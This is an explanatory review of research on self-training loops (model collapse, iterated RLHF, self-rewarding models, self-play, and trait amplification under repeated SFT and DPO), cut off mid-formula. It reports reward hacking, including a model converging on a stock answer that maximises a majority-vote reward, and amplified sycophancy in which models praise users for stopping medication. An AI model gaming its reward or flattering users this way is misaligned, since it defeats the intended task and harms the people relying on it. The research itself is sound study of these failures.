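# Do self-training loops converge or diverge? Evidence from model collapse, iterated RLHF, self-rewarding models, expert iteration and self-play

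## What is a self-training loop, and what counts as convergence?

Self-training is a way to improve a machine-learning model using material that the model itself produced. For example, a language model writes many responses, a test or judge picks out the better ones, and further training makes similar responses more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats. In semi-supervised learning, a model labels data that no person has labelled, then learns from its own labels. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) points to a long record of success with this method, with citations going back to 1965. The paper also discusses a newer finding that when successive models learn from their predecessors' outputs, rare content and variety can disappear and performance can degrade, which researchers call model collapse.

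Interest in self-training loops has grown because expert-written training data is expensive, and because human feedback may carry little information once a model matches the people who give it. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) make both arguments in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, and they define self-improvement as a process that is autonomous and continuous. It is autonomous if it runs without continuing human annotation, although outside checkers and reward models may take part. It is continuous if each round reuses the results of earlier ones. Loops in which people keep supplying judgements fall outside that definition, but their data for each round also depends on the model that the last round produced, which is the feature that matters for stability.

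### The general scheme

Almost every such loop fits one scheme. Call the model at round $t$ the policy $\pi_t$, meaning a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. One round then has four steps:

1. Sample responses from $\pi_t$ for a set of prompts.
2. Score the responses, or throw the worse ones away.
3. Combine what remains with any older data that the loop keeps.
4. Train on the result to obtain $\pi_{t+1}$, and return to the first step.

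Papers also call a round an iteration, generation, cycle or campaign, and the amount of training in a round varies greatly. In one round of *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the model generates 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems, and its weights are updated once. In one round of *Break Step* (2026), the model continues 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and a full fine-tuning run follows. Readers therefore can't compare "peaked at round 4" in one paper with "peaked at step 400" in another unless they know what each round involved.

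### What the loop optimises and what people want

The score in the second step is the proxy reward, which may come from a learned reward model, a judge or a vote. The gold reward is a trusted measure of the intended behaviour, such as accuracy against known answers. Researchers use it to check the proxy, not to train the policy. Raising the proxy reward without improving the intended behaviour is reward exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking.

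A small invented example shows how a proxy reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model is trained on three arithmetic problems and gives only two different answers to each. It is right 60% of the time on the first problem and 40% of the time on the other two. The proxy is a majority-vote reward. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer among the model's own samples, and 0 otherwise. With enough samples, the 60% answer wins every vote. Training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start.

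| Quantity, averaged over the three problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward (agreement with the majority) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gold reward (accuracy, or pass@1) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| pass@4 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Entropy of the answers, in bits | 0.97 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the starting policy, in bits | 0 | 0.74 |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A single sample gives a noisy estimate of it, so researchers average over several. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 per problem. Here pass@4 falls much further than pass@1 because the model has stopped producing correct answers that it used to find occasionally.

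Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$, measures how spread out the policy's choices are. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Usually $P$ is the current policy and $Q$ is the policy at the start of training, although some researchers compare consecutive rounds instead. In the example, entropy and KL have the same values on the problem the model now always gets right as on the two it now always gets wrong. They show that the policy has moved and narrowed, but not whether its answers have become more accurate.

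Real runs seldom get worse from the start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical course in which optimising the proxy first improves true quality and then reduces it. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when the proxy still rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model has improved at what the proxy measures, which is not quite the intended goal.

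### How a model learns from scored responses

Four training methods recur in this literature. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights to make a chosen response to a prompt more probable, token by token. It treats every example as correct, so in a loop built on SFT, only the selection step separates good responses from bad ones.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the scores directly. The model samples responses, and the update follows

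$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the advantage $A(y)$ is the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Responses that beat the average become more likely and the others less so.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular version that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages are roughly +1.7 and −0.6. GRPO also clips updates that would change a response's probability too sharply. When all eight answers earn the same reward, whether right or wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

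Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It widens the gap between their probabilities, measured relative to a frozen reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no fresh sampling during training. DPO becomes part of a loop when each round builds new pairs from the latest model's responses.

Reinforcement learning often carries a penalty on KL divergence, and DPO has one built in. The aim in both cases is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. Lambert derives the exact solution:

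$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is thus the reference policy tilted toward high reward, and a smaller $\beta$ means a steeper tilt.

### Four choices that distinguish one loop from another

Loops differ in where the signal comes from, what data they keep, whether each round resets or continues, and how hard each round optimises.

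In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and rank training signals by reliability, with formal proof checkers first, then program tests, learned judges, and a model's own confidence or self-agreement. They find that demonstrated improvement follows this order, though they call it a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Proof checkers, test suites and reference answers are verifiers, meaning checks outside the model. A loop without a verifier depends on a generation-verification gap, in which the model is better at picking out good responses than at producing them. Shafayat and colleagues expect their majority vote to help as long as that gap stays positive.

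*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes a "Replace" data regime, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's fresh output, from an "Accumulate" regime, in which earlier data stays in the training pool. Many practical loops also mix in human-written text.

A loop with resets trains a fresh copy of the original model every round. *Break Step* does this, so only text passes from one generation to the next. Continual training starts each round from the previous round's weights, so any quirk in those weights carries over. How strongly each round optimises depends on the number of candidates per prompt, the number of weight updates and $\beta$. Shafayat and colleagues use a KL coefficient of 0.001, which restrains the model very lightly.

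Whether each round resets to the original model affects how strongly the loop optimises. Suppose that the reward never changes and that each round reaches its optimum, which real training only approximates. If every round starts from the original model and uses it as the reference, the policy doesn't change after the first round. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the reweighting by reward compounds, and $T$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ give the same policy as one round with penalty $\beta/T$. For example, with $\beta=1$ and two equally likely responses, one earning 1 and the other 0, one round raises the probability of the rewarded response to 73%, and five such rounds raise it to 99.3%.

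### Five families of loop

In retraining on raw outputs, each model learns from text that the previous one generated, with no reward and little or no selection. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the usual result as an excess of common patterns and a gradual loss of rare ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons between responses, then trains the policy (the model that generates the responses) to score highly on that reward model. Iterated RLHF repeats the policy training, often after collecting new comparisons of the new policy's responses and retraining the reward model.

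In a self-rewarding loop, the model scores its own responses, either by grading them as a judge or by a method such as majority vote. No external check ties those scores to correctness.

Expert iteration samples many attempts, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and fine-tunes on them. The best-known early example for language models, STaR (2022), kept the chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer.

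In self-play, the model produces its own tasks or opponents as well as its own answers. R-Zero, for example, uses two copies of a model. One copy writes questions and gets the highest reward when the other copy's answers agree about half the time. The second copy then trains on its own majority answers.

R-Zero is thus a self-play loop with a self-rewarding signal, and such overlaps are common. A loop's four design choices are a better guide than its family name to whether it is likely to converge or diverge.

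### Four ways a loop can end

In the mathematical sense, a loop converges if its policies approach a limit, so that later rounds change the model less and less, even when their changes are added together. A loop can converge in this sense whether or not the model improves. Chen and colleagues use "convergent" more loosely, for improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. Training can still be unstable when the target is fixed. Their survey cites a coding experiment in which pass@1 rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, under a reward that programs could verify. Such a fall in true accuracy after an initial rise is training collapse, which differs from model collapse, a loss of variety.

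Ideally, a self-training loop improves a model until its performance plateaus. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics rose from 21.4% to 66.4% in 30 steps and was 65.2% at step 50. Fifty steps are too few to tell whether this is a plateau or the start of a decline. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4, but they date the real decline from round 9, so anyone who had stopped at round 8 would have reported a plateau. A training reward that levels off is even weaker evidence, because Rahman and colleagues found that the models whose reward levelled off fastest were the ones that had memorised their training problems.

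A loop can also converge without improving the model. *Context Collapse* (2026) analyses a simplified model that starts at the true parameters and retrains on its own synthetic data. If the loop keeps all earlier data, the error stays bounded and the sequence of models converges. No model in the sequence can be better than the first, so the loop can at best remain stable.

Some loops never settle. In the same analysis, a model that trains only on each round's fresh data drifts without limit, with probability one. Other loops may cycle, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always trains to beat its previous self. It goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never gets stronger even though it wins every match against its predecessor.

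The remaining outcome is convergence to a degenerate answer, which is the hardest to detect from a training log. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that optimising a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Shafayat and colleagues note that a model can earn the maximum reward even by giving the same response to every prompt. In their longer runs the model came close to doing this, writing near-random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. If a model answered "0" to every problem, every response in a GRPO group would earn a reward of 1, every advantage would be zero, and the reward would no longer change the policy. Judged by the proxy reward alone, that loop looks the same as one that has learned to solve every problem.

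## What happens when models are retrained on unfiltered outputs?

Even with no reward or selection step to exploit, a self-training loop can degrade its models, because each one learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output, and that sample always misses something. The simplest case replaces the language model with a bell curve, so that a few lines of algebra can describe the whole process.

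### A bell curve that learns from itself

Take a normal distribution (a Gaussian) with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Each round draws $n$ numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and throws the numbers away. The maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the curve under which the drawn numbers are most probable, has the sample average $\bar x$ as its mean and the following variance:

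$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The numbers lie at an average squared distance of $\sigma_t^2$ from the current curve's mean. But $\bar x$ has moved toward whatever the sample happened to contain, by $\sigma_t^2/n$ on the same squared scale, so the numbers lie a little closer to $\bar x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2\big]=\sigma_t^2-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma_t^2$$

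With $n=100$, the curve's expected variance falls by 1% each round. About 37% is left after 100 rounds, since $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, and it approaches zero in the long run.

Statisticians usually remove this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This keeps the expected variance at $\sigma_0^2$ in every round, but almost every run still loses its variance in the end. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1, and long products of such factors tend to shrink. For example, if the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one of each would leave 0.75 of the variance, and two of each would leave 0.56. In the Gaussian loop with $n=100$, the median run has about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, and roughly one run in four has more than it started with. After 1,000 rounds, the median is 0.004%, and only about one run in 80 is above its starting point.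 Those few runs have variances large enough to keep the average at $\sigma_0^2$.

The mean also drifts, because each round starts from the previous round's sample mean. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with the $n-1$ formula the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. In a typical run, the steps shrink along with the variance, so the mean settles at some wrong value. The expected distance diverges because of rare runs in which the variance grows very large. With the maximum-likelihood formula, which divides by $n$, the expected squared drift of the mean never exceeds $\sigma_0^2$. The choice between $n$ and $n-1$ therefore determines whether the average error diverges, but under either formula a typical run ends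 with almost no variance and the wrong mean.

Shumailov and colleagues consider a case closer to text, a list of possible items that each have their own probability. An item with probability $q$ is missing from a sample of $n$ with probability $(1-q)^n$. The next model then gives the missing item probability zero, so it can't come back. An item expected once per sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. Eventually one item remains, and each item's chance of being the last one equals its original probability. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses the tails (the rare content), from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Sampling error alone is enough for collapse, but two other errors can speed it up or slow it down: a model may be unable to represent the data, and training may not find the best fit.

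### The experiments that raised the alarm

In the best-known experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 125-million-parameter language model OPT-125m on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the tuned model each 64-token block of the training text, had it write the next 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on that output. They repeated this for nine generations after the first, in five separate runs. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits.

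The measured decline was milder than that sample suggests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. In the paper, Shumailov and colleagues give the later loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined the chart in an earlier version of the paper and found that perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In a second set of runs, Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, and performance declined only slightly. The models in those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the smaller decline may not be due only to the original data.

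The outputs were also not quite unfiltered. The models generated text with beam search, which follows several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one. This removes unlikely text before the next model is trained on it, so some of the lost variety may come from beam search. The later models became more predictable, but they also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated.

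*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2024) studied generative models in three kinds of training loop. The first used only synthetic data, the second added synthetic data to a fixed set of real data, and the third brought in fresh real data every round. Only the third avoided degradation, according to the summary in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024). In one test of the second loop, with the face generator StyleGAN2, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The paper concluded that quality or diversity must progressively fall without enough fresh real data in each generation.

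How fast this happens depends on the data. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) retrained image generators from scratch each round on their predecessors' pictures, using class labels as guidance. On handwritten digits, the pictures became repetitive but stayed legible. On ImageNet-5, a more varied set of photographs, they lost most recognisable object content within five rounds and turned into textures and blobs of colour. In both cases, the change from one round to the next shrank and levelled off, while the distance from the original data rose to a plateau. Comparing only consecutive rounds would therefore have shown the loop converging but missed its drift from the original data.

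### Replacing old data or keeping it

The Gaussian loop and the main OPT experiment both discard earlier data, which is called the "Replace" regime. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the "Accumulate" regime in a case that can be solved exactly. The true relation between inputs and labels is linear, $y=x\cdot w^*+\text{noise}$, and the first round fits weights $\hat w_1$ to $T$ real examples with $d$ input features. Each later round reuses the same inputs, generates new labels from the latest model, adds fresh noise and fits again.

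Write $e_n$ for the error that round $n$'s noise alone introduces into the weights. Under replacement, $\hat w_n=\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$, so every round adds a full new error to the old ones. Under accumulation, the fit is the average of the fits to all $n$ batches. The older batches average to $\hat w_{n-1}$ and the new batch gives $\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$, so

$$\hat w_n=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1}+\frac1n\big(\hat w_{n-1}+e_n\big)=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}.$$

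The noise is independent from round to round, so the expected squared errors add. If the first model's expected test error is $E_1=\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, then

$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=n\,E_1,\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}}=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1\approx1.64\,E_1.$$

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. Accumulation's larger dataset explains only part of the difference. If each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would be, the error still grows without limit, though only as fast as $\log n$.

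Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same pattern in neural networks. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch each round on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Test error rose under replacement, and rose faster when they sampled at a low temperature, a setting that favours likely words. Under accumulation it stayed level or fell. Error can't fall under the regression formula, but these models made only one pass over their data, so a growing dataset probably also gave them training they had lacked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.

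Accumulation worked less well for the variational autoencoder, a type of image generator. A model trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse, and details such as glasses disappeared from its pictures. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes collapse as mitigated rather than prevented when a loop levels off below the standard of its first model. Accumulation mitigates collapse in this sense in the regression case.

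Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out what accumulation does to the Gaussian. If the loop keeps all its old numbers, the expected loss of variance in round $k$ is a fraction $1/(nk^2)$ instead of $1/n$, and what remains settles at

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\Big)=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}.$$

For $n=100$ that is 98.4% of the original variance. The mean stops wandering as well. Its expected squared error settles at the other 1.6%.

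Accumulation requires each model to train on more data than the last, so Kazdan and colleagues tested an intermediate design in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. If every round adds the same amount of synthetic data, only about $1/t$ of the subset is real after $t$ rounds. They ran this design in five settings, from the Gaussian to fine-tuning and pretraining language models. Test error was always higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. They describe the decline in performance as "slow and gradual rather than explosive". They observed the levelling off but did not prove it, and they ran the simpler settings for only 100 rounds.

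They also varied the mix of real and synthetic data in a single round of fine-tuning Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. With about 1,000 real examples or fewer, some synthetic data helped. With more than that, synthetic data almost always hurt, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture containing ten times as many real examples. Accumulating data therefore does not necessarily make synthetic text harmless, since a mixture can be stable over many rounds and still be worse than its real part alone.

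### How much fresh data is enough?

Keeping old data preserves what the loop once knew about the world but adds nothing to it. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated what happens when new real data keeps arriving. Their model estimates how often each possible next word follows a given context. In round $t$ it trains on $n_t$ examples, and each is fresh real data with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise comes from the previous model. Let $R_t$ be the expected squared error after round $t$, and let $V$ be the expected error of a model that has seen a single real example, so that $R_0=V/n_0$. Then

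$$R_t=\frac{V}{n_t}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n_t}\Big)(1-\alpha_t)^2\,R_{t-1}.$$

The first term is new sampling error and the second is inherited error, which fresh data dilutes. If the share and the sample size stay fixed, the error settles at $R_0\big/\big(1-\tfrac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2\big)$. For 1,000 examples a round, the formula gives these values:

| Share of fresh real data | Long-run error, as a multiple of the first model's |
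|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 48 |
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 |

The top row shows the error of a model that has collapsed to a single word. Training on one percent fresh data prevents this collapse but still produces a poor model, so a claim that "some real data prevents collapse" means little without the percentage of real data.

With a fixed sample size, no later model beats the first on average. If the samples grow without limit and the real share stays above some fixed minimum, the error goes to zero. The error can go to zero even as the real share shrinks, provided the shares sum to infinity and the samples grow fast enough. For example, a real share of $1/t$ with samples of size $t^2$ is enough. With no fresh real data, larger synthetic samples can bring the error close to the first model's but never below it, even if data accumulates, because data that carries no new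 information about the truth can't improve on the best use of the original data. Even when later models improve on the first, a model trained on all the real data and none of the synthetic might do better still.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained small GPT-2-style models on film plots. Perplexity rose steeply with synthetic data only and slightly with accumulation. One of two schedules with fresh data produced an improvement, but the paper's text is inconsistent about which.

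In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first show that errors grow exponentially in recursive training without enough real data. They then have the model score its own outputs by its internal confidence and keep only some of them. They prove that this filter alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data is synthetic, and they extend the analysis to large language models. The filter uses nothing outside the model, so by Bakshi and Chakraborty's argument it can't supply new information about the world, though it may limit how fast errors compound. A bound on error also doesn't guarantee that rare content survives, and a filter that favours confident outputs could plausibly remove it. Selecting outputs with an outside verifier, by contrast, does add information.

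### Does collapse threaten real training?

Researchers disagree sharply about this, partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. The StyleGAN2 result shows the problem. Alemohammad and colleagues counted the doubled error as collapse because any increase qualified under their definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed to the plateau in the same chart as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because for them only unbounded error qualifies. Applied to the loops described so far, four of the definitions give these verdicts:

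| Meaning of "collapse" | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises above the first model's | Yes | Yes in regression, no on TinyStories |
| Error grows without limit | Yes in regression | No in regression |
| Variance falls to zero | Yes in the Gaussian | No, 98.4% remains at $n=100$ |
| Rare content disappears | Yes | Partly, as with the glasses |

Some of the pessimistic claims are correct under the broader meanings of collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues hold that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. By collapse they mean a lasting loss of performance compared with training on real data, which can occur even if performance plateaus. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a review of the field, makes the stronger claims that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause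 collapse, that larger models are more prone to amplifying it, and that recovery is nearly impossible.

The claim about recovery holds only in a closed loop, where lost items can't return. Adding real data gradually repairs the damage, so it is permanent only if no one still has that data. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula, each round multiplies inherited error by roughly $(1-\alpha)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, half the damage from any past round is gone within about four rounds.

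The rest of the dispute is about which experiments resemble the training of large commercial models. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement doesn't, because existing data stays available after a model is trained. Developers add to it (Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for the third) and filter it more carefully over time. They forecast that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor diverge, but that some rare content will be lost, though how much and how fast is unclear. Several of them, including Schaeffer, also wrote the main experimental papers on accumulation, so the forecast and those experiments are not fully independent. Bakshi and Chakraborty, who are not part of that group, also conclude that error stays bounded, but they are less impressed by accumulation because it never improves on the first model.

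One of the reassuring arguments is limited because it concerns only total collapse, the last stage of the process. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in the list-of-items model, the expected number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the amount of data times the entropy of the starting distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a fact that appears about once in the dataset has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round of replacement, however large the dataset is. Average test error barely changes when such facts are lost, and it doesn't measure whether a model's particular traits carry over to its successors.

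Evidence from the web itself is thin. The largest models in the experiments described here are Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned on about 12,500 initial examples. That is far from pretraining on trillions of tokens. The newest work that comes closer to web conditions is theoretical. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) analyses a loop in which fresh real and synthetic data arrive together and all earlier data stays available, without assuming a particular kind of model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers many models that learn from one another, as happens when their outputs are all published on the internet. A model in such a network collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of data. A model trained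 entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that generated the text learned only from stable sources.

Applying any of these results to a real corpus requires knowing how much of it is synthetic and which models generated that text. Bakshi and Chakraborty cite an estimate that language models had contributed to 5% of Wikipedia by 2024, but note that the mixture remains difficult to estimate. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, finds no procedure for judging an unlabelled corpus in the collapse experiments it reviews. A developer can therefore know the formula for the long-run error without knowing what value of $\alpha$ to use.

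## Do a model's traits grow when its successors learn from it?

If a model flatters its users slightly and its successor learns from its output, the successor might flatter them more, less or just as much. Cognitive scientists have asked a similar question about how a language changes when each generation learns it from the previous one. Their theory of this process, which they call iterated learning, makes a definite prediction.

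### Drift toward the learner's own bias

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) describes a chain of learners who share the same prior $P(h)$, the probability each learner gives a hypothesis $h$ before seeing data. Each learner sees data $d$ from its predecessor, updates to the posterior $P(h\mid d)\propto P(d\mid h)P(h)$, adopts one hypothesis and produces data for the next learner.

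Suppose each learner adopts a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior. If the previous generation's hypotheses already follow the prior, the next learner adopts $h$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h),$$

so the prior reproduces itself. As long as learners can move between all the hypotheses, the chain reaches this state from any starting point, however much data passes between generations. Matters change if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can be interpreted as a version of this rule.

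Their example has two languages, but the same numbers can describe two kinds of model, flattering and plain. Each learner sees one response from its predecessor. Half the time the prompt is uninformative, because both kinds would answer it alike. Otherwise the predecessor answers in character 95% of the time. The prior favours "flattering" at 60%. The formulas then give these chances that a model is flattering:

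| How learners choose | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the posterior | Plain | 36% | 50% | 56% | 60% |
| In proportion to the posterior | Flattering | 76% | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| Most probable hypothesis | Plain | 53% | 76% | 87% | 95% |
| Most probable hypothesis | Flattering | 98% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis exaggerate the prior because they choose the hypothesis it favours whenever an example is uninformative. A plain model has a flattering successor 52.5% of the time, while a flattering model has a plain successor 2.5% of the time. Any prior for flattery between 50% and 95%, even 51%, leads to flattering models 95% of the time in the long run. If every prompt were informative, that share would be 50%.

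Under either rule, a trait of the first model grows if the learners' prior favours it and fades otherwise.

Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They assumed that every generation shares the same prior and picks the most probable hypothesis, and concluded that the chain ends with all its probability on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior but possibly only a local one. This is stronger than the two-language result, where 5% of models remain plain indefinitely. As a remedy, they proposed filtering out unwanted hypotheses between generations, so that the chain settles on the remaining hypothesis with the highest prior probability. They tested the theory with models such as GPT-4, which inferred a rule from examples in the prompt and wrote new examples for the next model, with no change to the weights.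 They also warned that iterated DPO might carry a more serious risk of amplifying harmful biases.

### Seven traits, copied from model to model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They gave each starting model one of seven traits, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", a mystical effusiveness they call "bliss", pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which they instilled with examples of risky financial advice.

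For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 prompts from 1 to 100 on both the trait and coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in any round from the fourth onward was at least 15 points above that of the first model trained to have the trait, even if the score later fell.

In the SFT experiments, models with 4 or 70 billion parameters learned from their predecessors' answers to requests for advice, and training normally restarted from the original model each round. Most traits faded or held steady. The "lucky" trait grew when the researchers instilled it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 new ones per round. With 26 initial examples, it fell almost to zero by round 6. Larger samples of 250 or 1,000 responses per round preserved the "bliss" trait but didn't strengthen it, and in some runs it persisted for 20 rounds.

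Growth was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated the settings that had produced it, using new random seeds. When they kept the same first model, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats (25.3%), and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in only 1 of 170 (0.6%). The 0.6% figure makes growth look harder to reproduce than it is, because retraining often failed to instil the trait at all. For hopelessness, two extra training examples could turn a barely detectable trait into a strong one.

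The researchers also trained models on free-form documents, a small-scale imitation of pretraining on web text. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs: five for "bliss", five for the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. On a 32-billion-parameter model, "bliss" and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. The Nvidia result is hard to interpret because the prompts and the judge measured general caution rather than opinions about the company.

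Trait growth usually damaged the model. The "lucky" models ended up producing strings of emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies over and over. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since such a model is easy to spot and has little use. Sycophancy is an important exception, because the amplified models stayed fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A test of coherence alone would have missed the problem.

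Much of this agrees with the theory of iterated learning. Every round restarted from an original model, which scored only about 2 to 5 out of 100 for hopelessness, so the theory predicts that hopelessness should fade. Larger samples carry more evidence about the predecessor, which slows the fading and could explain why "bliss" lasted 20 rounds. The theory doesn't obviously explain the runs in which hopelessness rose above 80. Perhaps those models became repetitive, as language models easily do, and the judge scored repeated despair as stronger despair.

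### Why repeated preference training is different

DPO gave a very different result. In each round, Roe and colleagues paired a preferred response from the latest model with a rejected one from the original model, then continued training from the latest model's weights. On a 4-billion-parameter model, "bliss" grew strongly, "lucky" grew in most settings, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely grew. Some runs levelled off only after the trait had become extreme. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter in at least one run. In the "lucky" runs, the models' word choices became less predictable as the trait grew, so the growth wasn't simply a loss of variety.

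SFT trains a model to copy its predecessor, and a perfect copy would leave the trait unchanged. DPO trains it to resemble its predecessor more and the original model less, which pushes it further in whatever direction the predecessor had already moved. The next round's data then contains a larger difference. Traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back, so the comparison doesn't have to be with the original model.

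Continuing from the previous weights isn't enough by itself to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they trained one model continuously on its own documents, and resetting the weights made little difference in the SFT runs for hopelessness. Traits grew reliably only when training contrasted old and new responses and also continued from the previous weights.

When each round of DPO restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. In principle a reset doesn't guarantee this. Suppose DPO had unlimited pairs and trained to its exact optimum. It would multiply the starting model's probability for each response by

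$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{preferred}}}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

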